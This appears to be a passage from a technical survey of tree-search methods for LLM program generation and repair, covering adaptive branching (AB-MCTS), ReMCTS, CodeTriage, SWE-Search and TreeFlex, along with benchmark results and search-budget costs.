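On the 12 MLGym tasks, training raised Qwen's average from 0.72 to 1.01, slightly above the human best. Much of that average comes from the Titanic task, where the trained model's rescaled score works out to 3.6. Without that task, the average calculated from the published scores still shows a large rise, from about 0.52 to 0.77. The trained model beat o3 on six of the 12 tasks at up to a fifth of the inference cost, though training takes additional compute.

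The clearest gain was on a maze game in which the player sees only part of the maze, so a good program needs some form of memory. Networks with memory were unstable at first, and the score-based searches dropped them. The o3 scientist identified the need for memory but went back to simpler networks that were scoring well at the time. The trained Qwen model returned to the memory design and refined it until it scored 53.0, compared with 51.2 for o3 and 52.5 for the best human result.

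## Starting afresh or refining

Each expansion either adds width to the tree, by writing another program from the same starting point, or adds depth, by improving a program that an earlier call produced. Best-of-N, also called repeated sampling, only adds width, so it never repairs a program that is nearly right. Sequential refinement always rewrites the latest program, so it only adds depth and can spend its whole budget on a design that was wrong from the start. ERA tends to add depth within a single search because its formula soon stops selecting the starting script.

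### Why a fixed number of children fits badly

A game search tries each legal move from a position once, since the same move always leads to the same new position. A language model's answers to one prompt vary, so asking again can produce a better one. If one fresh attempt in 20 solves a task, five attempts will include a success 23% of the time, and 50 attempts will 92% of the time. Limiting the search to five children per node loses most of that gain.

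Many tree searches with language models do limit the number of children per node. In *Wider or Deeper?*, a paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI, Inoue, Misaki and colleagues (2025) use one such search as their baseline. It creates five children when it expands a node and never adds more. They also tried other widths on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, with the model DeepSeek-V3. The search solved 42.9% of problems with three children per node, 43.2% with five and 40.2% with ten. Results varied by about two points between runs, and only the drop at ten was larger than that, though only slightly.

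Progressive widening, an older remedy from game search, caps a node's number of children at k × n^α, which grows with the node's number of visits n. Inoue and colleagues tested three settings with a newer version of DeepSeek-V3 and 128 model calls per problem. The caps below are for a node with 128 visits.

| Setting | Cap on children | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, α = 0.45 | 9 | 48.7% |
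| k = 5, α = 0.5 | 57 | 50.7% |
| k = 10, α = 0.55 | 144 | 50.5% |

In the last setting, the cap at the root stays above the number of visits throughout the search, so the search is just repeated sampling if it adds a child whenever the cap allows, as progressive widening normally does. Three versions of Sakana's method solved between 48.9% and 51.8%, so on this test the method did no better than a loose cap, though it has the advantage that nobody has to choose the cap.

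### Adaptive branching

Sakana's method, adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS), gives every node an extra option, GEN, which generates another child of that node. Each model call involves five steps.

1. The search starts at the root, which holds only the task description.
2. For GEN and for each existing child, it estimates a probability distribution for the score of the program it would get by going that way.
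3. It draws one random number from each distribution and follows the option with the highest draw.
4. If that option is GEN, the model writes a new program from the current node. Otherwise the search moves to the chosen child and repeats steps 2 and 3. If it arrives at a program with no children, the model rewrites that program.
5. The scoring code runs the new program, and the search adds the score to the records of the nodes above it.

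Steps 2 and 3 are known as Thompson sampling. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw even when its average is lower. In the earlier slot-machine example, the upper confidence bound always picks machine B next, which has the lower average but few plays, whereas Thompson sampling would pick B about one time in six.

Inoue and colleagues give two reasons for using Thompson sampling. GEN has no children, so the search can't compute an upper confidence bound for it. The random draws also let several workers run at once without all choosing the same program, which can happen with ERA's formula.

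#### Two ways to estimate the next score

The hard part is estimating the score of a program that doesn't exist yet. The first version, AB-MCTS-M, uses a mixed model, a statistical method for data that fall into groups. Each child and all its descendants form one group j, and the model assumes that

score = α_j + σ_y ε, with α_j = μ + σ_α ε_j

Here α_j is the quality of group j, μ is the average quality of all groups, σ_α measures how much groups differ, and σ_y measures how much scores vary within a group. Both ε terms are random draws from a standard normal distribution. GEN counts as a new group with no results, so its estimate comes from μ and σ_α. If the existing children differ widely, GEN's distribution is wide, because a new child might be much better than any of them. The search refits this model by simulation at every node it passes, which adds little to the total time when each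 program runs for minutes.

The second version, AB-MCTS-A, needs only simple arithmetic. At each node, the search first chooses between GEN and CONT. If it picks CONT, it then chooses which existing child to continue with. For scores between 0 and 1, each option has a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown proportion. Its two parameters, a and b, both start at 0.5, and each score r adds r to a and 1 − r to b. The mean is a/(a + b). A variant based on the normal distribution handles scores outside this range. The Beta update is designed for yes-or-no results, but Inoue and colleagues apply it to fractional scores and report that it works well in practice.

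#### One decision with numbers

Inoue and colleagues illustrate the method with a small tree, whose scores determine the Beta parameters below. The root has three children, which score 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The first child has two children, which score 0.8 and 1.0, and the third has one, which scores 0.3. At the root, GEN's record holds the scores of the root's direct children, and CONT's holds the scores of all later rewrites.

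| Choice | Option | Scores on record | a | b | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the root | GEN | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| | CONT | 0.8, 1.0, 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| Which child | First | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| | Second | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| | Third | 0.2, 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| At the first child | GEN | 0.8, 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| | CONT | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

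Rewrites have scored better than fresh programs, so CONT has the higher mean, but the distributions overlap. GEN would have the higher draw about 19% of the time, and the search would then start afresh. Suppose instead that CONT wins at the root, the search picks the first child, and GEN wins there. The model rewrites the first child, and the new program scores only 0.5. That lowers the first child's mean from 0.78 to 0.72 and CONT's mean at the root from 0.65 to 0.62. GEN's mean at the root stays at 0.38, so a fresh start is now slightly more likely.

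In the Beta version, if 39 fresh programs score 0.2 and one scores 1, GEN's mean is about 0.23 and its distribution is narrow, so the search gives little weight to the chance of another perfect program. The mixed model is less prone to this problem because its estimate includes the spread of individual scores.

Both versions start from assumptions suited to scores between 0 and 1. Changing those assumptions made little difference on LiveCodeBench, but scores far outside that range, like those in ERA's flu forecasts, would need rescaling first. ERA doesn't need this step because it uses ranks.

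### Tests against simpler searches

Inoue and colleagues compared AB-MCTS with repeated sampling, sequential refinement and standard tree search with five children per node, mostly with 128 model calls per problem. They used DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both much weaker than current models.

The methods differed most clearly on ARC-AGI. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The score that guides the search is the share of example pairs the program gets right. The table shows each method's average result over three runs on 100 puzzles with GPT-4o. A method solves a puzzle if either of its two final answers is correct.

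| Method | Puzzles solved | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| AB-MCTS-A (Beta) | 14.0 | 2.1 |
| AB-MCTS-A (normal) | 13.0 | 3.6 |
| AB-MCTS-M | 12.3 | 1.2 |
| Standard tree search | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Sequential refinement | 8.7 | 0.9 |

Starting afresh every time did best, and adaptive branching came close because it can search nearly as widely. Its Beta and normal versions branch widely more readily than the mixed model does. To reach a program ten levels down, AB-MCTS-A has to choose CONT over GEN ten times in a row, so deep programs are rare. In its searches on LiveCodeBench, about 30% of the nodes that had children had three or fewer, and some had more than 100. With the mixed model, about 90% had three or fewer, and the widest nodes had around 40.

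On LiveCodeBench with DeepSeek-V3, sequential refinement beat repeated sampling, and standard tree search did best, ahead of every version of AB-MCTS.

An earlier version of the paper reports that AB-MCTS with GPT-4o beat both repeated sampling and standard tree search at most budgets on CodeContests, another set of programming problems. With DeepSeek-V3 and up to 512 calls, the methods were about equal until 64 calls, after which the Beta version and the mixed model did better.

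The MLE-Bench tests are closest to the tasks ERA works on, because each candidate is a complete machine-learning script with a graded score. They are also the weakest evidence. Inoue and colleagues ran only three competitions, once each, because each script could use a powerful graphics processor for up to an hour. They used GPT-4o and tested only the mixed-model version of their method, AB-MCTS-M. The best simple method differed every time. Sequential refinement was best at predicting the properties of transparent conductors, where repeated sampling made no progress. Standard tree search kept improving at identifying who wrote horror stories, and repeated sampling was well ahead at predicting which requests for free pizza would succeed. AB-MCTS-M did well on all three, though in the earlier version of the paper, which used DeepSeek-V3, it finished slightly behind repeated sampling on the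 pizza task.

These results suggest that AB-MCTS is seldom far from the best method for a task, which is useful when nobody knows in advance whether width or depth will work better. But it often does worse than whichever simple method suits the task.

### Choosing which model to call

Different models have different strengths, so the search can also decide which one writes the next program. Inoue and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In one, the search picks a place in the tree as before, then uses Thompson sampling to pick a model based on the scores of all the programs each model has written. In the other, every node has a separate GEN option for each model. The search finds the best option for each model at that node and follows the one with the highest draw, so it can favor one model for first drafts and later switch to another that is better at repairs.

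They tested the second design on the 120 public problems of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, with 250 calls per problem. Repeated sampling with OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct program for 23% of them, and AB-MCTS-A with the same model found one for 27.5%, a gain of five or six problems. Adding Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised the figure to just over 30%. When one model quickly did well on a puzzle's examples, the search mostly kept using that model. On harder puzzles, it divided its calls more evenly among the models. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a puzzle that no model solved alone, but that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini solved by building on an incorrect program from o4-mini.

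The percentages count a puzzle as solved if any of the 250 programs was right, but a user would have to identify that program. When a simple rule picked two final answers per puzzle, the three-model search scored 19.2%. The experiment also doesn't show whether the search's choice of model mattered, because Inoue and colleagues ran repeated sampling only with o4-mini. Dividing the calls equally among the three models might have scored as well.

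*MARTI-MARS²* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to training. It uses a Beta distribution for each model to guide which one expands the next node, then uses the scores of the resulting programs to train the models. Two different 32-billion-parameter models trained together did better than one model playing several roles, and reached 77.7% on a code-generation benchmark. Because training changed the models, this result gives little evidence of how well the selection rule works.

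### Independent tests in 2026

In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) tested AB-MCTS on repairing faulty Python programs. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B to build 5,001 complete trees in advance, with three proposed edits per program and a depth of up to four edits. Every tree contained at least one working program. Each method then explored the same trees, so the methods differed only in the order of expansion. The table gives the average amount of search needed to find the first working program.

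| Method | Programs tried | Output tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| AB-MCTS | 14.6 | 18.1 |
| REx | 14.9 | 17.0 |
| Random choice | 16.5 | 19.0 |
| Depth first | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Breadth first | 17.1 | 22.4 |

AB-MCTS tried 12% fewer programs than random choice, while going only deep or only wide did no better than random. REx, an older method that applies Thompson sampling to the share of tests each program passes, nearly tied with AB-MCTS, and the two tied in a separate test with eleven other models. Going only deep used slightly fewer tokens than AB-MCTS. However, the test leaves out AB-MCTS's main feature, because no program could have more than three children.

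*Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) compares four selection rules on ten datasets in a system that chooses machine-learning algorithms and their settings. PUCT had the best average rank, 1.65, followed by Thompson sampling at 2.50. PUCT could use the system's helpful prior information about which branches were promising, but Thompson sampling, as tested there, could not.

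### When to go wide and when to go deep

Starting afresh (width) suits tasks where a new attempt has a fair chance of being entirely right and a wrong program offers few clues to the right one. This is probably true of ARC-AGI, where a small edit can rarely fix a program built on the wrong rule for a puzzle. Refining (depth) suits tasks where the score rises in small steps or the error messages point to what needs fixing.

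The strength of the model matters too. In the repair trees, 62% of the programs that Qwen3-Coder-30B could fix needed at least two successive edits, compared with 36% for the stronger Nemotron-Cascade2. A model that usually succeeds in one edit needs less depth, so a search that suited a weaker model may go too deep for a stronger one.

Tracking how often a rewrite beats its parent, and how often a fresh program comes close to the best score so far, can show when the balance between refining and starting afresh is wrong. A search is too deep if its long chains have stopped improving and the few fresh programs score about as well as the refined ones. It is too wide if fresh programs have stopped beating the best score while most rewrites of good programs still improve on them. These signs are inferred from the experiments, and Inoue and colleagues did not test them. They do propose something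 similar for future work, in which repeated low scores would be taken as a sign of a hard problem and the search would switch from the mixed model to the wider AB-MCTS-A.

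## Searching when tests only say pass or fail

ERA's tasks give every program a graded score, but writing a specified function or repairing a bug is usually scored only as pass or fail. Until a program passes, the search needs another value signal to choose which failed attempt to work on.

The share of tests passed, the obvious signal for a search to follow, is a poor measure of how much work remains. Suppose a function should sort a list. One attempt sorts in the wrong direction and fails nine of ten tests, but needs only a one-word fix. Another returns the list unchanged and passes the three tests whose input is already in order. A search that follows the pass rate will work on the second attempt, even though the first is closer to correct.

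Sharony and colleagues give an example from their repair trees. The task was to count how many jobs fit into a shared time limit, and the starting program passed three of seven tests. Two edits each raised that to five, but neither led to a working program within the limit of four successive edits. A third edit left it at three passing tests, and both of the tree's working programs descended from that edit.

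Across all 5,001 trees, always editing the program with the best pass rate took 17.0 attempts on average to find a fix, compared with 16.5 for random choice. This rule made the same sequence of choices as depth-first search on 99.7% of the trees, probably because many programs tied on pass rate. REx and AB-MCTS, which combine the pass rate with exploration, beat random choice, so the pass rate is still somewhat informative.

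### Substitutes for a score

| Signal | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visible tests passed | How many known cases the program handles now | The same share can hide one fault or several |
| Error messages | Where and how the program failed | They are text, so they can't rank programs by themselves |
| A model's critique | A model's opinion of whether the code does what the task asks | The opinion can be confidently wrong |
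| A verifier run on partial programs | Whether the code so far meets a formal specification | Someone has to write the specification |
| A learned estimate of remaining work | The likely number of edits before a fix | Training needs a large record of past repairs |

### ReMCTS and its memory of failures

*ReMCTS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines test results, error messages and a model's critique in a search over short Python functions. Each node holds a complete program, its total reward and visit count, the results of running it, and the last three "reflections" from its branch. A reflection is a short record that the model writes after a failure, giving the type of error, the symptom, the likely cause, a repair hint and the severity.

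The search walks down from the root and at each step takes the child with the highest value of

average reward + 1.4 × √(ln(N_parent + 1) / (N + 1)) + H

where N is the child's visit count and N_parent its parent's. The first two terms are the usual upper confidence bound. The third, H, adjusts for past failures:

H = 0.4 × Conf − 0.6 × Risk

Conf is high when the branch's recent errors were mild, its reward has been rising and its reflections contain repair hints. Risk is high when the branch's recent errors share many of their words with serious errors recorded anywhere in the tree.

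The model then writes up to five new programs. Its prompt contains the current program and feedback, the branch's recent reflections, and the two most similar failures from the whole tree. Each program runs in a sandbox, and the model reflects on any failure. The search then passes the reward up the path. The search empties the shared memory before the next task.

When the search can see some tests, the reward is

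0.6 × share of visible tests passed + 0.2 × execution checks + 0.2 × model's review

and the search accepts a program only if it passes all the visible tests. On one of the two benchmarks, MBPP, the search sees a single test per task, so the first term can only be 0 or 0.6. Any difference between two failing programs then comes from the execution checks and the review.

Without tests, the search relies on indirect evidence. It checks the function's name and arguments, runs four simple assertions that a model writes from the task description, and gets a review. If any of this evidence is missing, the search leaves it out of the average instead of counting it as a failure.

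#### Results with and without visible tests

Wang and colleagues tried five models on HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (427 tasks), with at most eight rounds of search per task. Direct generation means one attempt without tests or search. The table shows the percentage of final programs that passed a separate set of hidden tests.

| Model | Dataset | Direct | Search without tests | Search with visible tests |
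|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | HumanEval | 60.4 | 69.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MBPP | 53.4 | 51.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | HumanEval | 79.9 | 86.6 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | MBPP | 64.2 | 66.7 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | HumanEval | 82.9 | 78.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | MBPP | 67.0 | 60.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | HumanEval | 89.6 | 89.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | MBPP | 71.9 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | HumanEval | 80.5 | 95.1 | 98.8 |
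| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MBPP | 72.6 | 72.8 | 81.0 |

Search with visible tests beat direct generation in eight of the ten pairs, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. Search without tests was less stable, beating direct generation in five pairs and doing worse in four.

Indirect evidence can lead the search to accept a wrong program. In one example, the task was to find the smallest rotation that turns a string back into itself. Qwen3-14B wrote a program that returned −1 instead of the string's length when only a full rotation would work. The program failed some of the model-written assertions, but the search accepted it because its name, arguments and syntax were fine and the reviewer judged it favorably.

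The eight wins don't show that tree search itself helps, because ReMCTS had both visible tests and many more attempts than direct generation. Wang and colleagues also gave the same visible tests to a simple loop that keeps repairing one program, in the style of an earlier method called Reflexion. ReMCTS scored 2 to 7 points higher than this loop on HumanEval across three models, but 8 to 13 points lower on MBPP.

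The results with tests may also be inflated. In all 24 baseline and ablation runs with visible tests, every program the search accepted also passed the hidden tests. MBPP has only one visible test per task, so some accepted programs should fail the hidden ones. Wang and colleagues state that hidden tests never guided the search, but the perfect pass rate raises the possibility that the two sets of tests overlapped.

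#### Ablations

Removing the shared memory lowered the success rate by about one percentage point on average over 12 settings. The clearest drop was on MBPP with visible tests, where Qwen3-8B fell from 74.2% to 69.6%. Removing the branch's own reflections lowered the success rate in five settings, raised it in three and made no difference in four.

A version with neither memory, and without H in its selection rule, did worse in all six settings with visible tests, by 5.1 points on average, which is much more than either memory contributed alone. The two memories probably overlap, so when one is missing the other still supplies most of the useful warnings. In one task, the model confused "keep the first occurrence" with "keep elements that occur once". A reflection recorded the mistake, and a later program got it right.

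Requiring at least three rounds of search before accepting a program helped in seven of the ten pairs without tests, and the average gain across all ten was 1.6 points. It made almost no difference with visible tests, because passing them was already a reliable reason to stop. The trees stayed small, averaging 3 to 12 nodes with average maximum depths below two, so most searches compared a few first drafts and their immediate repairs.

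### Estimating the work that remains

In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony and colleagues trained a small model, CodeTriage, to predict a proposed edit's solve distance. This is the smallest number of successive edits, including the proposed one, that leads to a program passing every test, so an edit that fixes the program immediately has a distance of 1. AlphaZero's value network instead predicts who will win.

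CodeTriage learned from repair trees of the same kind as the 5,001 test trees. Before writing each revised program, Qwen3-Coder-30B diagnosed the failure and described the edit in words. A full tree has three edits per program and four levels, which makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 programs below the starting one. The whole collection covers about 8,700 hard Python problems and four million programs. Sharony and colleagues trained CodeTriage on 22,690 trees in which at least one program worked, and tested it on different problems.

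Some branches reached the depth limit without a fix, but a fifth edit might have succeeded. For an edit with b steps left before the limit, such a branch shows only that the distance is greater than b. Medical studies have the same problem with patients who are still alive when the study ends, and CodeTriage borrows the standard solution. Let p_t be the predicted probability that the distance is exactly t, and F(m) the probability that it is at most m. The training loss is

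−log p_t, if the branch reached a fix in t edits

−log(1 − F(b)), if it reached none

The second line penalises the model for assigning high probability to a fix within b steps when none appeared, but does not penalise predictions of a later fix.

#### How the estimate orders the queue

Writing and testing a program is expensive, but the proposed edits already exist as text. CodeTriage reads the test output, the diagnosis and the wording of the edit, plus four numbers such as the pass rate. It gives each edit the priority

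s = (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(b)) / b

The search keeps all untried edits, from every program in the tree, in one queue. It takes the edit with the highest priority, has the repair model write and test the edited program, and adds the edits proposed for that program to the queue.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two edits each have four steps left. The first has a 40% chance of fixing the program at once and no chance later, so its priority is 0.40. The second has a 60% chance overall, but F is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 over the four steps, so its priority is 0.375. The search tries the first edit before the second.

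#### Savings

On the 5,001 test trees, CodeTriage needed 11.5 programs on average to find a fix, 21% fewer than AB-MCTS and 30% fewer than random choice. It used 12% fewer output tokens than REx, which used the fewest of the other methods. In the job-counting example, it went back to the branch with the low pass rate and found a fix after 14 programs, while the best of the other methods needed 41 on average. Scoring the edits for a whole search took about as much compute as half an expansion.

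The text given to the model matters most. On a second set of held-out trees, the full model needed 11.8 programs. It needed 13.6 without the test output and diagnosis, 14.4 without the text of the edit, and 17.1 with only the four numbers, which is no better than random choice did on the test trees. A version trained only to rank edits to the same program needed 13.3, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from comparing edits across the tree.

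The savings shrank when Sharony and colleagues used the same trained model, without retraining, with eleven other repair models. With a budget of 16 programs, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of problems and REx 83.8%, and CodeTriage tried 4% fewer programs. For two of the eleven models, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. These models fixed about half of the problems on the first attempt, so a better queue had less room to reduce the number of programs tried. The first test was also more favourable because its trees came from the model that had produced the training records, and every tree contained a fix.

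#### The debt to puzzles

Researchers applied learned search to puzzles before they applied it to code. A Rubik's cube is either solved or unsolved, and counting the stickers in the right place is a poor measure of progress because solving the last pieces means disturbing finished ones. DeepCubeA, published by Agostinelli and colleagues in 2019, uses a neural network to estimate how many moves a scrambled cube is from the solution, then uses that estimate to choose which position to explore next. Q* search, a later method from some of the same researchers, ranks moves before generating the positions they lead to, and CodeTriage ranks edits in the same way.

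The cube is an easier case because researchers can make as many practice positions as they like by scrambling a solved one, and a given turn always has the same effect. With code, the model can write a different program each time it carries out the same proposed edit, and Sharony and colleagues had to run millions of programs to get their distances.

### Checking unfinished work

Some searches build a program piece by piece and need to judge it before it is complete. A verifier can do this when the programmer writes a formal specification, such as a contract requiring a search function to return a position that holds the target. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares three verification languages. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does much of the proof, and the main obstacle is writing code and annotations in a form it accepts. In Lean, the difficulty is finding the proof steps, which the programmer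 supplies.

*VerMCTS* (2024) puts a verifier for Dafny or Coq, another proof language, inside a Monte Carlo tree search. A language model with no extra training writes the program from left to right, and the verifier checks the part written so far. The search can drop a faulty beginning before the model writes the rest. Each check still gives only a verdict, but the search receives many verdicts per program instead of one at the end. A beginning that passes may still have no correct completion, and the verifier can't detect a mistake in the specification.

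Models trained to score unfinished work are less reliable, as Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They used a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer, to guide several kinds of tree search on 23 sets of mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the steps. The baseline, best-of-N, generated eight complete solutions and used the PRM only to pick one.

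| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, eight solutions | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

No tree search beat best-of-N, although most generated far more text. Greedy best-first search always extends the unfinished solution that the reward model scores highest, so it depends most on that model. It reached a final answer only 53% of the time.

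The scores were too noisy to guide the search well. Their correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N scores only finished solutions, where the scores are most accurate, whereas a step-by-step search also uses the early scores and tends to follow steps that the model overrates. Wei and colleagues warn that when a judge's scores correlate only weakly with correctness, extra search can even lower accuracy.

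The experiment covers one small model and its matching reward model, on mathematics problems. But a model that critiques a half-finished repair faces the same difficulty, and running the code resolves it only if the available tests cover the fault.

### Repairs in whole repositories

Repository-scale repair depends heavily on such judgements. In the SWE-bench benchmark, an agent receives a real issue from a GitHub project and must find and change the relevant files, then check the result. Hidden tests determine whether the repair works, and the agent can run only the project's existing tests and any it writes itself.

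Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, applied Monte Carlo tree search to this problem. Each node is a state of the repository and the agent's work so far, and each edge is an action such as searching for a file, planning, editing or running a test. The software saves states in a structure like Git's commit history, so the search can return to any of them. A second model, the value agent, reads the whole path and gives it a score and a written explanation. The search then selects by

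V + C × √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)) + α × e^(−β(d−1)) − γ × √d

where V is the value agent's score, N(s) and N(s,a) are the visit counts of the state and the action, and d is the depth. The last two terms encourage exploration near the root and discourage very long paths.

The value agent's written explanation helps when the search tries again from an earlier state. In one example, the agent edited the code, saw its tests pass and stopped. The value agent pointed out cases the tests had missed and gave a low score. On the second attempt, the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then found a correct repair.

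Search raised GPT-4o's success rate on 300 issues from 25.7% to 31.0%. The relative gain averaged 23% over five models, but the search could take up to 100 steps and the baseline was not given an equal computing budget. When a search had produced a correct repair, selecting by the value agent's scores found it 73% of the time, and a final debate between models found it 84% of the time. The value agent gave low scores to sensible file searches until Antoniades and colleagues wrote separate instructions for judging searches, plans and edits.

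Later systems keep the saved states but rely less on a fixed formula. *SWE-Replay* (2026) stores past attempts and restarts from a chosen step in one of them, or sometimes from scratch. *SPROUT* (2026) trains an agent to choose where to branch, using a verifier's feedback on the failed attempt. It also restores the whole working environment, because if only the conversation is rewound, it no longer matches the files the agent has since changed. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) still scores individual steps, using a process reward model guided by a rubric.

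#### TreeFlex

*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) drops node scores and uses one language model in two roles. In the first role, the model reads a short summary of every saved state, picks a state to resume and writes an instruction. In the second, it works from that state, with the repository restored, until it saves a new state or proposes a repair. It then returns to the first role and either approves the repair or continues the search elsewhere.

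Li and colleagues at Meta trained both roles together by reinforcement learning on 250 repair tasks. The main reward was 1 if the official tests passed and 0 otherwise, so the pass or fail result trained the model instead of guiding each search. With a 9-billion-parameter model, TreeFlex resolved 54.9% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The main competing method, FoldAgent, hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only their reports. It resolved 43.3% after its own training.

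The gap had been wider before training, when TreeFlex resolved 51.1% and FoldAgent 31.7%. A better prompt raised the untrained FoldAgent to 49.5%, so much of the gap came from how it used its branches. After training, TreeFlex took 29 minutes per attempt and FoldAgent took six. Training made TreeFlex branch less. The share of test runs that went back to an earlier state fell from 43% to 12%, while the success rate rose by 3.8 points.

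## Setting the search budget

A repair search can stop as soon as a program passes every test. A search with a graded score has no such end point, so the person running it has to set a budget and watch the scores to judge whether extending it is worthwhile.

### From programs to money

The owner can state a search budget in candidate programs, model tokens, machine time or money. The number of programs, n, fixes the rest:

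cost = n × (prompt tokens × prompt price + reply tokens × reply price + minutes × machine price)

The tokens and minutes are averages per program that Aygün and colleagues published for ERA's six scientific tasks. The cost estimates for 500 programs combine these averages with assumed round prices of $1 per million prompt tokens, $5 per million reply tokens, $0.50 an hour for a graphics processor (GPU) and $0.05 an hour for an ordinary processor (CPU). Prices differ widely between models and change often, so the dollar figures are only illustrations.

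| Task | Prompt tokens per program | Reply tokens per program | Minutes per program | Model cost for 500 | Machine hours for 500 | Machine cost for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital forecasts | 9,607 | 3,392 | 1.2 (CPU) | $13 | 10 | $0.50 |
| Difficult integrals | 224,415 | 6,074 | 1.5 (CPU) | $127 | 13 | $0.60 |
| Batch integration | 16,171 | 4,183 | 8.0 (GPU) | $19 | 67 | $33 |
| Satellite images | 7,186 | 3,172 | 16.4 (GPU) | $12 | 137 | $68 |
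| General forecasting | 15,828 | 9,308 | 53.3 (CPU) | $31 | 444 | $22 |
| Zebrafish neurons | 16,809 | 8,036 | 192.2 (GPU) | $28 | 1,602 | $801 |

A search of 500 programs for the hospital forecasts uses 4.8 million prompt tokens ($4.80), 1.7 million reply tokens ($8.50) and ten hours on an ordinary processor ($0.50), about $14 in all. The zebrafish search costs about $830, mostly because its programs occupy a GPU for 1,602 hours; its model bill is only twice as large. Model use accounts for 96% of the cost of the first search and 3% of the second.

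The integrals search has the largest model bill, even though its programs run in 90 seconds. Aygün and colleagues explain that images in the prompt inflated the prompt's token count. Checking the first few prompts would catch this kind of waste.

Running programs in parallel shortens the search but doesn't reduce the total compute. Aygün and colleagues report that a batch integration search of 500 programs took about seven hours and used 67 machine hours, so about ten programs must have been running at a time. A new program can't build on one that is still running, so running all 500 at once would turn the search into best-of-N.

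A project usually needs several searches. For batch integration, the team ran three searches for each of 11 starting methods, a total of 33 searches and 16,500 programs. This would cost about $1,700 at the assumed prices.

### Jumps in the best score

Researchers usually track a search by plotting the best score so far against the number of programs tried. Aygün and colleagues report that this curve levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs. Their searches ran for 300 programs on each of 92 forecasting datasets, 500 on batch integration, about 1,000 on the integrals and satellite images, and 2,000 on the hospital forecasts.

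The curve rises in jumps. In the integrals search, where a perfect score is 0, the published tree gives these values:

| Programs so far | Best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −27.8 |
| 59 | −6.72 |
| 161 | −4.30 |
| 361 | −2.10 |
| 686 | −2.07 |
| 687 | −0.88 |
| 1,014 | −0.85 |

A jump in the score usually comes from a change of method, and the programs that follow mostly adjust that method's settings. On the satellite images, where a higher score is better, the best score rose from 0.485 to 0.632 when program 15 changed the error measure that the image network was trained to reduce. It rose from 0.735 to 0.756 when program 49 swapped part of the network for a stronger one. By program 102 the score was 0.793, and the other 900 or so programs added 0.022.

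Improvements tend to shrink because a crude program has large faults that almost any competent rewrite will fix, and each fix leaves less to gain. Chance alone would also make new records rarer. If every program were an independent draw from the same pool, the nth program would beat all earlier ones with probability 1/n. The first 100 programs would include about 5.2 records on average, and the next 900 only 2.3 more.

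A search can do better than this because later programs can build on a successful one. When ERA finds a new best program, it rewrites that program next. In the integrals search, the jump at program 687 was followed by small gains at programs 747 and 764, and then the curve flattened again.

### What a level curve proves

A flat curve shows that one model, with one prompt and one score, has stopped finding improvements at a useful rate, but the best program found may still be far from the best possible. In the integrals search, the curve was almost flat for 325 programs before the jump at program 687, so someone who stopped at program 600 would have had good reason to think the search was finished. In the batch integration search, the most important step came at program 429 of 500.

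A new prompt or score can also restart progress. ERA's general forecasting program improved again when the researchers changed the instructions between searches. In the zebrafish task, the first search produced a model that beat every published method except at predicting the next time step, where a much slower video model was better. The score for that search averaged over all 32 steps, so improving the next step alone had little effect on it. Aygün and colleagues then ran a second search tuned for that step, and its best model beat the published methods there too.

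Small late gains may also be noise. Aygün and colleagues told Referee 3 that scores varied by around 5% from run to run. On the satellite images, the last 900 programs raised the score by less than 3%. If the 5% figure applies there, a second search from scratch could have gained as much as those 900 programs did.

### Why FunSearch needed a million samples

FunSearch used on the order of a million samples, AlphaEvolve needed thousands, and ERA searched at most 2,000 programs. *BRAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) puts more recent systems at around a hundred evaluations per run.

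Better models explain much of the fall in the number of attempts. A model that improves the best program once in 50 attempts needs about 200 times fewer attempts per improvement than one that does so once in 10,000. ERA's prompts also give the model far more information than FunSearch's did, including the logs and often a published method to implement.

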